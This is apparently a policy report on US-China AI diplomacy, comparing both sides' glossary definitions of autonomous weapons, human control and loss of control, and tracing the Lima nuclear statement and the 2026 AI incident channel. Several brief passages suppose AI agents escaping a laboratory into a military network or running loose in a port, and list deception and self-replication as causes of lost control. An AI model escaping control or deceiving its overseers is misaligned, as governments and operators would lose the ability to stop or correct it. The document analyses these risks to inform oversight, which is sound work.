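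- It carries a payload capable of killing.
- No human intervenes or has control at any stage of the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It carries out lethal tasks regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions in ways that people did not predict.

An acceptable system may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, lets people intervene at any time and follows the laws of war.

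A small flying munition might circle over an area for an hour, searching for enemy radars, then dive at one and explode without further human approval. Its operator could call it back until the dive begins. Israel has sold radar-hunting munitions for decades, and China was an early customer.

This munition is plainly an autonomous weapon under the American definition because it picks its own targets. It falls outside China's unacceptable class because the operator can recall it. It also attacks only radars, and its software doesn't rewrite itself in flight. It clearly has only the first of the five features. A Chinese diplomat could call for a ban on unacceptable weapons while an American diplomat opposed a ban on autonomous ones, and the two might still agree about this munition.

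The munition may not belong in the acceptable class either, since nobody can intervene during the dive. If it had no recall function, nobody could stop it at all, so it would fail the test for an acceptable weapon. But it would still lack two features of an unacceptable one, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. Under the working paper, unacceptable systems should have the five features without being limited to them, which suggests that a weapon must have all five. Many real weapons would then fall between the two classes, and a state could keep almost any design out of the prohibited class by adding a way to stop it.

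### Who is in control, and how much

The entries for "meaningful human control", however, suggest that the Chinese definition is the stricter one. The American version, from an earlier paper by Horowitz and Scharre, has three parts: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the action is lawful; and engineers have designed and tested the weapon properly and its operators have had the right training.

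The Chinese experts point out that the phrase is used by scholars and is not an official military term. In their understanding, it requires people to confirm the machine's work at critical points, such as when it verifies the target, when it aims and just before it strikes.

A well-informed commander could satisfy the American version by making a careful decision to launch the radar-hunting munition. The Chinese version would also require someone to confirm the particular radar before the munition attacked it. The American version is stricter when an exhausted officer approves a target every ten seconds without reading the details, because the officer has confirmed each strike but has not made an informed decision about any of them. Each team's wording could therefore miss a safeguard that the other's includes. The Pentagon's directive doesn't use the phrase either, and calls for human "judgment"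 instead.

The two lists define the related idea of controllability differently. Under the Chinese definition, an AI system is controllable if people can direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate it, and if a human remains responsible for what it does. The American list puts the ability to switch a system off under a separate term, "governability", and defines controllability as people's ability to understand, regulate and manage how the system reaches its decisions. Nobody can yet explain in detail how a large model reaches a decision, so such a model may be governable in the American sense without being fully controllable. A Chinese official could reasonably call the same model controllable because its off switch works and somebody is accountable for it.

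### A fault that lasts one minute

The American experts describe loss of control as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". They list misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication among the possible causes. This definition depends on what people can still do, so a system may behave very badly without meeting it if its operators can oversee and direct it.

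Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "out of control" in Chinese writing on AI, so the legal scholar Li Qiang wrote one for the glossary. Under this definition, a system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The "or" is also in the Chinese original.

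Suppose an AI system that balances a city's electricity supply starts cutting off the wrong districts. Engineers notice within a minute, switch it off and run the grid by hand. This would not be a loss of control under the American definition, because people could oversee the system and stop it, but it might be under the Chinese one, because the system did not do what people intended. Taken literally, that half of the Chinese definition would cover many ordinary faults. Li probably means something more serious, because the paper's introduction links the term to abnormal behaviour that people can no longer properly manage.

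The agent loose in B's port would meet both definitions, as would most events that could start a war. In milder cases, the differing definitions could cause misunderstandings. China might report a loss of control that engineers had already ended, and an American duty officer might wake the president. An American official might see no reason to report the same fault, and Beijing might suspect a cover-up when it found out. Either government could avoid much of this by saying plainly whether anyone can still stop the system.

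Li's paper also uses "loss of control" for something Americans would normally call misuse. It quotes the warning about terrorists in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as a case of "loss of control" over weapons knowledge, which can happen even when the model is working perfectly.

The paper ends with two tests from international law for a state's control over an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state helps organise or plan the group's military actions as well as paying or equipping it. "Effective control" is narrower and requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests that lawyers could apply both tests to AI systems by analogy. Courts developed the tests largely to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts, which could complicate a notification. If A tells B that it has lost control of an agent, B's lawyers may suspect A of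 preparing a defence against paying for the damage. A notification is supposed to carry no admission of fault, and B may also want assurance that A is not using it to deny responsibility.

The American list has another similar-sounding entry, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which covers two scenarios. In the first, a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot halt quickly. In the second, a government uses a military AI system, perhaps on purpose, when leaders can't tell which of their own moves will escalate the conflict or whether the rival's moves are intentional. The crisis in this second scenario is out of control even though the AI system may be working as its commander intended.

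### Twenty per cent of a population

The American team defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a country's people, or immediately put at least half of its infrastructure or habitable environment out of use, even temporarily. Its definition of existential risk applies the same thresholds to the whole world.

The numerical thresholds make these definitions easy to test, but they produce some odd results. The population threshold of 20 per cent is nearly 70 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China, so an engineered disease that killed ten million Americans would fall well short of it. However, a power failure that shut down most of a country for an afternoon could qualify, because the damage to infrastructure need not be permanent. On a literal reading, the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April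 2025 might have been a catastrophe, although it lasted less than a day in most places. The existential threshold is also lower than usual, since philosophers generally reserve the term for human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future.

The Chinese list of risk terms came out of the same round of talks, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025. The two sides proposed 20 terms, and each then defined nine of them, according to the summary of Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The summary doesn't list the nine or include figures to compare with the American thresholds. The Americans added nine terms of their own a month after the meeting, including catastrophic and existential risk, so the Chinese and American sets probably match.

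Even identical figures would do little to help an official decide whether to call the other capital. China's rules on workplace accidents put a disaster in the most serious category at 30 deaths. An AI incident could kill thousands and bring two navies to the edge of war without killing anywhere near 20 per cent of any country's population. Thresholds that high are better suited to deciding which dangers deserve years of joint research.

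The American entries on escalation may also be too coarse for practical use. They distinguish intentional from unintentional escalation but group accidental and inadvertent escalation together. The difference is considerable for a government deciding how to reply, because in an inadvertent case somebody did order the first act.

### One word for safety and security

In English, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from deliberate harm. Chinese commonly uses one word, *anquan*, for both. A Chinese official who reports "an AI *anquan* incident" may mean a malfunction or an attack. The interpreter has to choose an English word and, if the official doesn't explain further, may end up answering the question B wanted the official to answer during the port crisis.

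Nuclear specialists had to distinguish safety from security across languages before AI specialists did. The Chinese title of the P5 glossary's chapter on nuclear safety and security uses *anquan* for safety and *anbao* for security. The Russian word *bezopasnost* can mean either, so the Russian title adds the word "physical" to mark security. French, like English, has two words. The Chinese distinction works for reactors and plutonium stores, but the glossary doesn't use it throughout, since it translates the "security" in "positive security assurances" as *anquan*.

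AI specialists have no settled convention for translating such terms. In the Chinese text of the 2024 list, Tsinghua CISS quotes the government's wish for weapons that are *anquan*, *kekao* and *kekong*, and the English version translates these as "secure, reliable, manageable". The later paper on loss of control uses the same three Chinese words, but translates them as "safe, reliable, and controllable". An American who compared only the English texts might wrongly think that China had moved from worrying about enemies to worrying about accidents, and from management to the stronger idea of control. The later paper also translates *anquan* in both ways, as "safety" in the name of the governance framework and as "security" in a phrase about international peace.

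Translation from English into Chinese can also lose information. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to show that it would concentrate on crime and national security. A Chinese translator could have kept the same name, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security".

Because *anquan* covers both safety and security, Chinese speakers can use it when a system first goes wrong and they may not know whether the cause is a fault or an intruder. English speakers have to say "safety or security" or guess. Once the facts are known, Chinese and American messages could both specify the cause without either language needing a new word.

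### Definitions that bind nobody

The most obvious weakness of the AI glossaries is that no government has to follow them. Brookings says that none of its definitions is "official or authoritative" and that official policy will replace them as it develops. This may already be happening to the American definition of an autonomous weapon, since the White House has ordered a revision of the directive that contains it. The glossaries also lag behind the diplomacy. The American one has no entry for "super intelligence", a term used in the texts of the September 2026 summit.

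Official status would help less than one might expect. Five governments negotiated the P5 glossary over several years, yet according to its foreword it has no legal status and commits nobody to any position. The AI lists are closer to policy than their disclaimers suggest, at least on weapons, where both teams copied from government documents. Other entries are further from policy. The Chinese entry on loss of control, for example, is mostly the work of one scholar, and an American official calling Beijing can't assume that the person who answers has read it.

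The two parallel lists of definitions are most useful for preparing negotiators and interpreters. Someone who has read both knows to ask a Chinese counterpart whether a system that is "out of control" is still running. Colin Kahl wants to go further and develop common definitions. Parallel lists can't supply these, because two governments signing one text still have to choose a single wording. Publishing the lists may make that choice harder by giving each team a definition to defend.

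### What vagueness is good for

Diplomats often need words that each side can read in its own way. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, China held the American crew for 11 days and demanded an apology. The US ambassador sent a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for the plane's landing without verbal clearance. Chinese officials translated this into language closer to a formal apology, American officials insisted that they had not apologised, and the crew flew home. If both governments had been held to one agreed definition of "sorry", the crew's release could have taken longer.

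The case is a good argument against trying to define everything. But the ambiguous wording worked because both governments knew the facts they cared about most, namely that the plane was on the runway and the crew was alive, and each needed something it could present to its own public. During an ongoing incident, the receiving side needs facts, such as whether an agent has been switched off, and a phrase with two meanings can lead engineers to protect the wrong system.

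Vague terms can also postpone a dispute to a worse moment. Two governments might agree to keep AI weapons "under human control" when one means a careful decision at launch and the other means a confirmation before each strike. They would discover the difference when a munition attacked something without anyone confirming the target, and each would have grounds to accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

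### Terms that give too much away

Governments also avoid precise terms because definitions reveal plans. If the five nuclear powers had defined "no first use", they would have had to discuss whether the promise still holds after, say, a conventional attack on nuclear missiles. A rival's planners could have learned from the answer what they could bomb without provoking a nuclear response. Similarly, if an AI glossary stated how much interference with a military network a government regarded as an attack, a rival could plan to stay just below that level.

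The current lists reveal little of this kind because they draw mainly on public documents. That makes them safe to publish but limits what intelligence services and military commanders can learn from them. The radar-hunting munition illustrates a different danger. Once a rule depends on a definition, engineers can design weapons that narrowly avoid the rule, and a state that expects this has a reason to propose a definition that suits its own weapons.

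Dong Ting (2025), a member of the Tsinghua working group, regards defining AI risk as a form of power, exercised by making one definition the "unquestioned 'scientific consensus'". On this view, whoever decides which risks are unacceptable has already decided much of what regulators will do. That gives a country good reason to distrust a list written by its rival. It also helps to explain why both teams accepted parallel lists, since publishing the American thresholds for catastrophe on a website did not make them China's.

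These concerns are much stronger for some words than for others. The definitions of "deterrence" and "human control" affect what a military may do in war. A rival would learn almost nothing about strategy from definitions of words such as "stopped", "isolated" and "copied", which B's engineers would need first. The nuclear powers made a similar choice in their glossary, which includes a paragraph on how to tell a broken seal from an intact one but leaves out deterrence.

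## US-China statements on human control of nuclear and military decisions

In November 2024, six months after their governments' first official talks on AI had gone badly, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not settle any of the differences that their countries' experts had found over the meaning of "human control". Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi had reached a broader agreement that covered military decisions in general.

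### A first meeting with two agendas

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through such talks. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), is two sentences long, and the second mostly describes the location of the country house where they met. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result modest and the details of the talks unclear.

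In April 2024 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed in Beijing to hold the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024) reported. American officials then said they did not want joint technical work and would not negotiate over "technology protection policies", according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). Those policies include the export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a category broad enough to include chips.

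The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, who included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the agencies on both sides. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired for China, according to the ministry's account (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*). He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry, so the people who would operate military AI apparently did not attend.

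The US and China issued separate summaries of their first AI dialogue and no joint statement. Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* that the Americans complained about China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese about US "restrictions and pressure". China also wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules for AI.

Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and once handled a state visit by Xi for the White House, later called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Hass, who was not part of the delegation, said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of what they would discuss and achieve. Similarly, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export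 controls lifted. When the Americans raised runaway AI, the Chinese dismissed the worry as academic and turned to the controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the same outlet that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap".

These are mostly American judgements. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China sent diplomats partly because it saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes months of preparation and two governments that were satisfied to have met. Both accounts could be right, since the governments could have prepared for months without agreeing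 on the purpose of the talks. Center, who had co-led the American team, was still wary of such diplomacy in September 2026, when he told NPR he had doubts about that week's summit (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026).

### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's English text, which its Ministry of Commerce posted as *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same phrase but says the leaders "stressed" the need.

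The American sentence doesn't mention AI, although the paragraph around it is about AI. A shorter Chinese item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), explicitly calls for human control "instead of AI". The grammar of the Chinese-language report by Han Mo and Yang Yijun (2024) also allows a slightly different reading, that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons. Both readings require human control of a launch order.

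The nuclear statement is the only military commitment that both governments published. According to the American account, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but the Chinese account has no such sentence. In the American account, the leaders also affirmed a need to address AI's risks, while the corresponding passage in the Chinese account refers only to cooperation and "AI for good".

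Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before and had not agreed on it at Woodside. "You need to start somewhere," he said (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He was worried about the longer-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

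GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months. When a reporter asked Sullivan why Beijing would accept in Lima what it had recently declined to sign at an international meeting in Seoul, he said only Beijing could explain. One possible reason is that the Lima sentence required little of China, since it neither limited Chinese warheads nor gave anyone a right to inspect. Experts in the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had also already agreed on the idea, according to Colin Kahl, who led the American side, in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

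### What the president sees on the screen

The Lima statement covers the decision to launch but not the information a leader would base it on. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show changing numbers of incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers determined that the alarm was false. People were in control throughout, so an AI warning system could cause a similar false alarm without violating what Biden and Xi agreed.

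US policy already went further than the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" plausibly covers early warning, and "executing" covers the steps between the president's order and the launch. The Lima statement uses neither word. The Biden administration had repeated the Pentagon's rule in October 2024, three weeks before Lima, as a prohibition on certain uses of AI.

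The sentence doesn't cover targeting advice either. A president told that missiles will land in 20 minutes might be given three options, ranked by software that has already discarded a fourth. The president would still make the decision, but would have little chance of noticing the missing option. The sentence also doesn't specify which human must be in control. A leader who feared being killed in a first strike could give launch authority to a colonel in a bunker and still comply with the wording.

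The Lima statement does not cover conventional weapons, although they could start a nuclear crisis. For example, an American underwater drone that chooses its own course might begin to follow a Chinese submarine carrying nuclear missiles. No machine would have made a nuclear decision, but Chinese commanders may fear that they are about to lose the submarine, which would make the human decision that the statement protects more dangerous.

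### The other nuclear powers

Before Geneva, the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match the American position, according to BusinessLIVE. Britain and France had already done so in 2022, when they joined the United States in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. The paper used the broader formula, which covers actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. China has therefore accepted a narrower promise than the three Western powers made.

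Russia had not made the same promise of human control by the time of the Lima meeting. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, nicknamed "Dead Hand", which was built to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with Moscow, and a small crew in a bunker would then decide whether to launch. If those accounts are right, Moscow could make the promise without dismantling Perimeter, because the system leaves the final decision to people.

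India and Pakistan each reserve nuclear decisions to a command authority headed by the prime minister, under arrangements that predate today's AI. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it would be awkward for it to make a public promise about launching them. North Korea is the hardest case. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatically" may only mean that officers would have standing orders, but a government that wants its enemies to believe retaliation is certain has little reason to clarify the wording.

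Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, argues that nuclear norms began between two powers and then "percolated out" to others. Norms may spread this way to governments that want to look responsible, but probably not to North Korea, which relies on looking dangerous.

### Three versions from one interview

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*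 (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, includes all three remarks.

The two versions describe quite different agreements. American and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about "any military decisions" would forbid that, while a rule about "major" actions would not. Neither president is likely to have given up his navy's last defence against missiles in a conversation with the other, so the narrower version is more believable. The two governments would still have to work out what counts as major, and they might disagree over an incident such as the sinking of an uncrewed boat, which the navy responsible could consider minor.

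"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement. Under Bessent's last version, a general could approve an operation and let software choose a thousand targets the same day, because a human was involved in starting it. "Super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. If Chinese officials understood the term that way, they may have agreed to restrict something that no army yet has.

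A Chinese text would help to settle these points, but the Reuters report cites neither a Chinese official nor a written agreement and relies on a statement by the US Treasury secretary. Eight days later, the technology site TechRadar noted in a headline that neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). After the Lima meeting, too, the American account described an agreement on military AI in general and the Chinese account did not, which gives some reason for caution. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

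Even so, the interview marks a change of tone. In May, after visiting Beijing, Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to talk about guardrails while the two countries were competing, in remarks Geopolitechs reproduced. In November, Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

### Promises nobody can check

Sceptics can fairly say that no outsider could tell whether either country broke these promises. Software in a command bunker is even harder to inspect than software in a drone, and no nuclear power would let a rival examine how it orders a launch.

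The United States and China have made an unverifiable nuclear promise before. In June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim nuclear missiles at each other's countries, although crews could have re-aimed them within minutes. Despite the agreement, Jiang did not take Clinton's call after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade eleven months later.

The Lima statement may also describe what both governments would have done anyway. Sullivan came close to conceding this when he said there was no imminent risk. Political leaders seldom want to share the power to start a nuclear war, and Xi, who has purged several of the generals in charge of China's missiles, seems especially unlikely to delegate it to software. But the incentives could change if a government came to fear, as Qi describes, that AI would find its hidden missiles and it would lose them. That fear might tempt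 it to automate retaliation, which is easier to rule out now, while nobody wants it.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, does not think arms control suits AI at this stage. He said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He recommends discussing standards, principles and guidelines instead. The Lima sentence is a principle, so his argument is a reason not to expect a treaty soon, but not an objection to declarations.

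Supporters hope that a declaration will give later negotiators an agreed starting point. The best precedent is the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which also could not be verified. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let inspectors check that it was followed, though Gorbachev's wish to cut military spending probably mattered more than the statement. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, and the next month Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on alert.

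The Lima statement has a mixed record. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" and urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but he had no assurance that they would. Direct official contact on AI safety then stopped for about two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If Bessent's account is right, the presidents extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other military decisions when they returned to the subject in Shenzhen. This is decent evidence that the principle survived the change from a Democratic to a Republican administration, though fear of newer AI models may have done more than the principle to revive the talks.

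A public promise is also harder to break openly. A Chinese or American leader who announced an automatic launch system would have to explain to allies, and to his own officers, why he was abandoning a principle his country had endorsed. A promise does less to prevent secret violations. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no provision for inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Secrecy is somewhat less useful for an automatic nuclear system, because a government that wants automatic retaliation to deter its enemies has to let them know about it.

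Without waiting for verification, the United States could next ask China to add the word "informing", which Britain and France accepted in 2022, to the Lima sentence. Chinese officials might well suspect a trap, since they would then have to discuss how far their early-warning system relies on AI. But American officials would have to answer the same question, and for both countries a false alarm is a more likely danger than a machine with launch authority.

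## The US-China AI incident channel agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents two months before Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions. The channel is much closer to what B needed on the night its port failed than any statement on human control. But each government has published only one sentence about it, and by early December there was no public sign that anyone was on duty at either end.

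### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no agenda. Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the trip. He said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that Chinese officials did not confirm that timetable.

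The talks began about 18 weeks later, on Sunday 20 September, when Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported in its last sentence that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

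Diplomats and White House security staff led the AI talks in Geneva in 2024, but the officials who negotiate tariffs led the 2026 talks. These officials meet often (New York was their eighth round) and can get quick answers from their presidents. But a trade war could end the AI talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that the two countries should make the most of their own strengths in AI and not guard against each other, and that they could continue discussing AI's risks and benefits, according to the Chinese-language service of Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. Trump agreed that they should keep talking but was reluctant to add new guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

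On the last day of the visit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although before the leaders met American officials had announced plans for an incident line. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet that included an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The Chinese government published its own text the next day.

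### Two texts, one agreement

ChinaTechNews quotes the two passages on AI. They follow the same order and use much of the same wording, so officials probably drafted them together.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
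| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The American text describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese text says the two sides have agreed to create it. Their accounts of the Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts, differed in the same way. The White House announced in September that the board had begun operating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's commerce ministry dated the board's first meeting to 13 November, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A body that the White House describes as established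 may therefore not have met yet. For the channel, however, both governments said only that they had agreed to set it up.

The word "next" probably means both governments count the New York talks as the first exchange. A meeting in October would have fit "by November" but not "in November", and a meeting in December would be late under either text.

Xinhua's English report used a slightly different phrase, a channel for "AI-related incidents". Taken literally, this is broader, because a fire at a data centre is related to AI even if every model inside is working correctly. A news agency's shorthand is weak evidence of what negotiators meant, but a duty officer would need to know which phrase applied.

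The US and Chinese accounts differ most in what they call the technology. The White House fact sheet states that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, China's foreign ministry recorded Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi calling for coordination on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese officials seem willing to quote Trump's term without using it themselves.

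### What counts as super intelligence

Trump proposed the new name on social media because he disliked the word "artificial". On 29 September, four days after the fact sheet, he signed an executive order requiring the US government to say "super intelligence" and stop recognising the old term. According to CCTV News' *World Weekly: A turning point for AI in China and the US?* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, he said that "artificial" suggests something fake, like the media, whereas this technology is real. The same day, he hosted a "super intelligence lunch" at the White House for the heads of the big technology companies.

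The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already popularised "superintelligence", in its usual sense of a mind far beyond human ability, in a 2014 book of that name. Trump used "super intelligence" as a new name for existing technology, so his term also covers chatbots that draft emails.

Neither government's passage defines its term. It is much more likely than not that SI is just a new name for AI, in which case the two texts cover the same incidents. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. An executive order cannot change that law. But the definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, so it gives little help in deciding which failures warrant contacting Beijing.

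If an official took "super intelligence" in Bostrom's sense, the channel would cover almost nothing that has happened so far. The chatbot behind the reported plan to board a Chinese ship, for example, was clearly not better than people at almost everything. An American official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing call could therefore say that the chatbot's mistake did not involve super intelligence, and nothing in the fact sheet would prove the official wrong. The excuse would be awkward, though, because the administration itself uses the term much more broadly.

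Bessent gave a third description of the channel in a speech on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that either government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving "its SI models". The word "models" suggests the general-purpose systems that companies release, more than the software that steers a naval drone. It is also unclear what makes a model a country's own. If a gang in a third country attacked American hospitals with a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing might attribute the incident to the gang, while Washington might point out that the model was Chinese.

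The Chinese wording looks broader, since "AI" could include a crash between driverless taxis or a faked video of a minister. But it leaves just as much room for avoiding a call, because "incident" is undefined and a Chinese official could decide that an escaped agent was a routine fault.

### What the texts leave out

Leaders' announcements seldom include duty rosters, and the two governments may have settled more in private. In public they have left these matters open:

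- Neither September text sets a threshold. Bessent later limited the channel to "serious" incidents without explaining what makes one serious.
- Neither government has named the office that will answer. Bessent led the work on the American side, but it does not follow that the Treasury would take the calls. A commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *What did China and the US actually discuss on AI?* (2026), noted that no Chinese agency had clearly taken on the job.
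- There is no deadline. Bessent spoke of prompt warnings but gave no number of hours for sending or acknowledging one.
- Nothing obliges the government that receives a warning to reply, share data or hold back from retaliating while engineers investigate.
- The texts do not mention criminals or terrorists, although Bessent had described keeping powerful models from non-state actors as the purpose of the talks in May.
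- They neither include nor exclude military systems.

The Huxiu commentator thinks the hardest of these disputes is over who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security. If each side sets the threshold alone, Washington could demand warnings about Chinese faults without reporting similar faults of its own. China therefore insists on equal treatment. Christopher LaRoche, a specialist cited by EconoTimes, points out that the two sides also lack a common understanding of how to respond to a notice.

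It is especially unclear whether the channel covers military AI. At the same summit, the presidents agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, which suggests they meant the AI channel for civilian accidents. Treasury and trade officials would also be an unusual choice to discuss a military incident such as a drone swarm. But an AI agent that escapes from a company's laboratory and enters a military network would fall under both channels, and officials on each might assume the other was handling it.

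The Huxiu commentator argues that a military incident prompted the agreement. CNN published the story of the misidentified ship on 18 September, the trade teams met in New York two days later, and the channel appeared in writing within the week. The argument depends entirely on this order of dates, and the commentator acknowledges that neither government has connected the events. The presidents had already promised AI talks in May, and experts had been proposing an incident channel since at least 2024. The story may still have made it easier to agree. If so, a purely civilian channel would not cover the kind of military incident that helped create it.

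### Is anyone answering?

The best evidence that the channel is working comes from Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society. In early October CCTV News quoted him as saying that, as he understood it, the channel had started to operate. Rudd knows many officials in both capitals, so his remark deserves some weight. He may have meant something informal, such as an exchange of phone numbers between Bessent's staff and He Lifeng's.

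On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that Washington and Beijing were still establishing the direct channel, according to Sputnik. AsiaOne's report on his 20 November television interview mentions neither a working channel nor a meeting of the AI dialogue.

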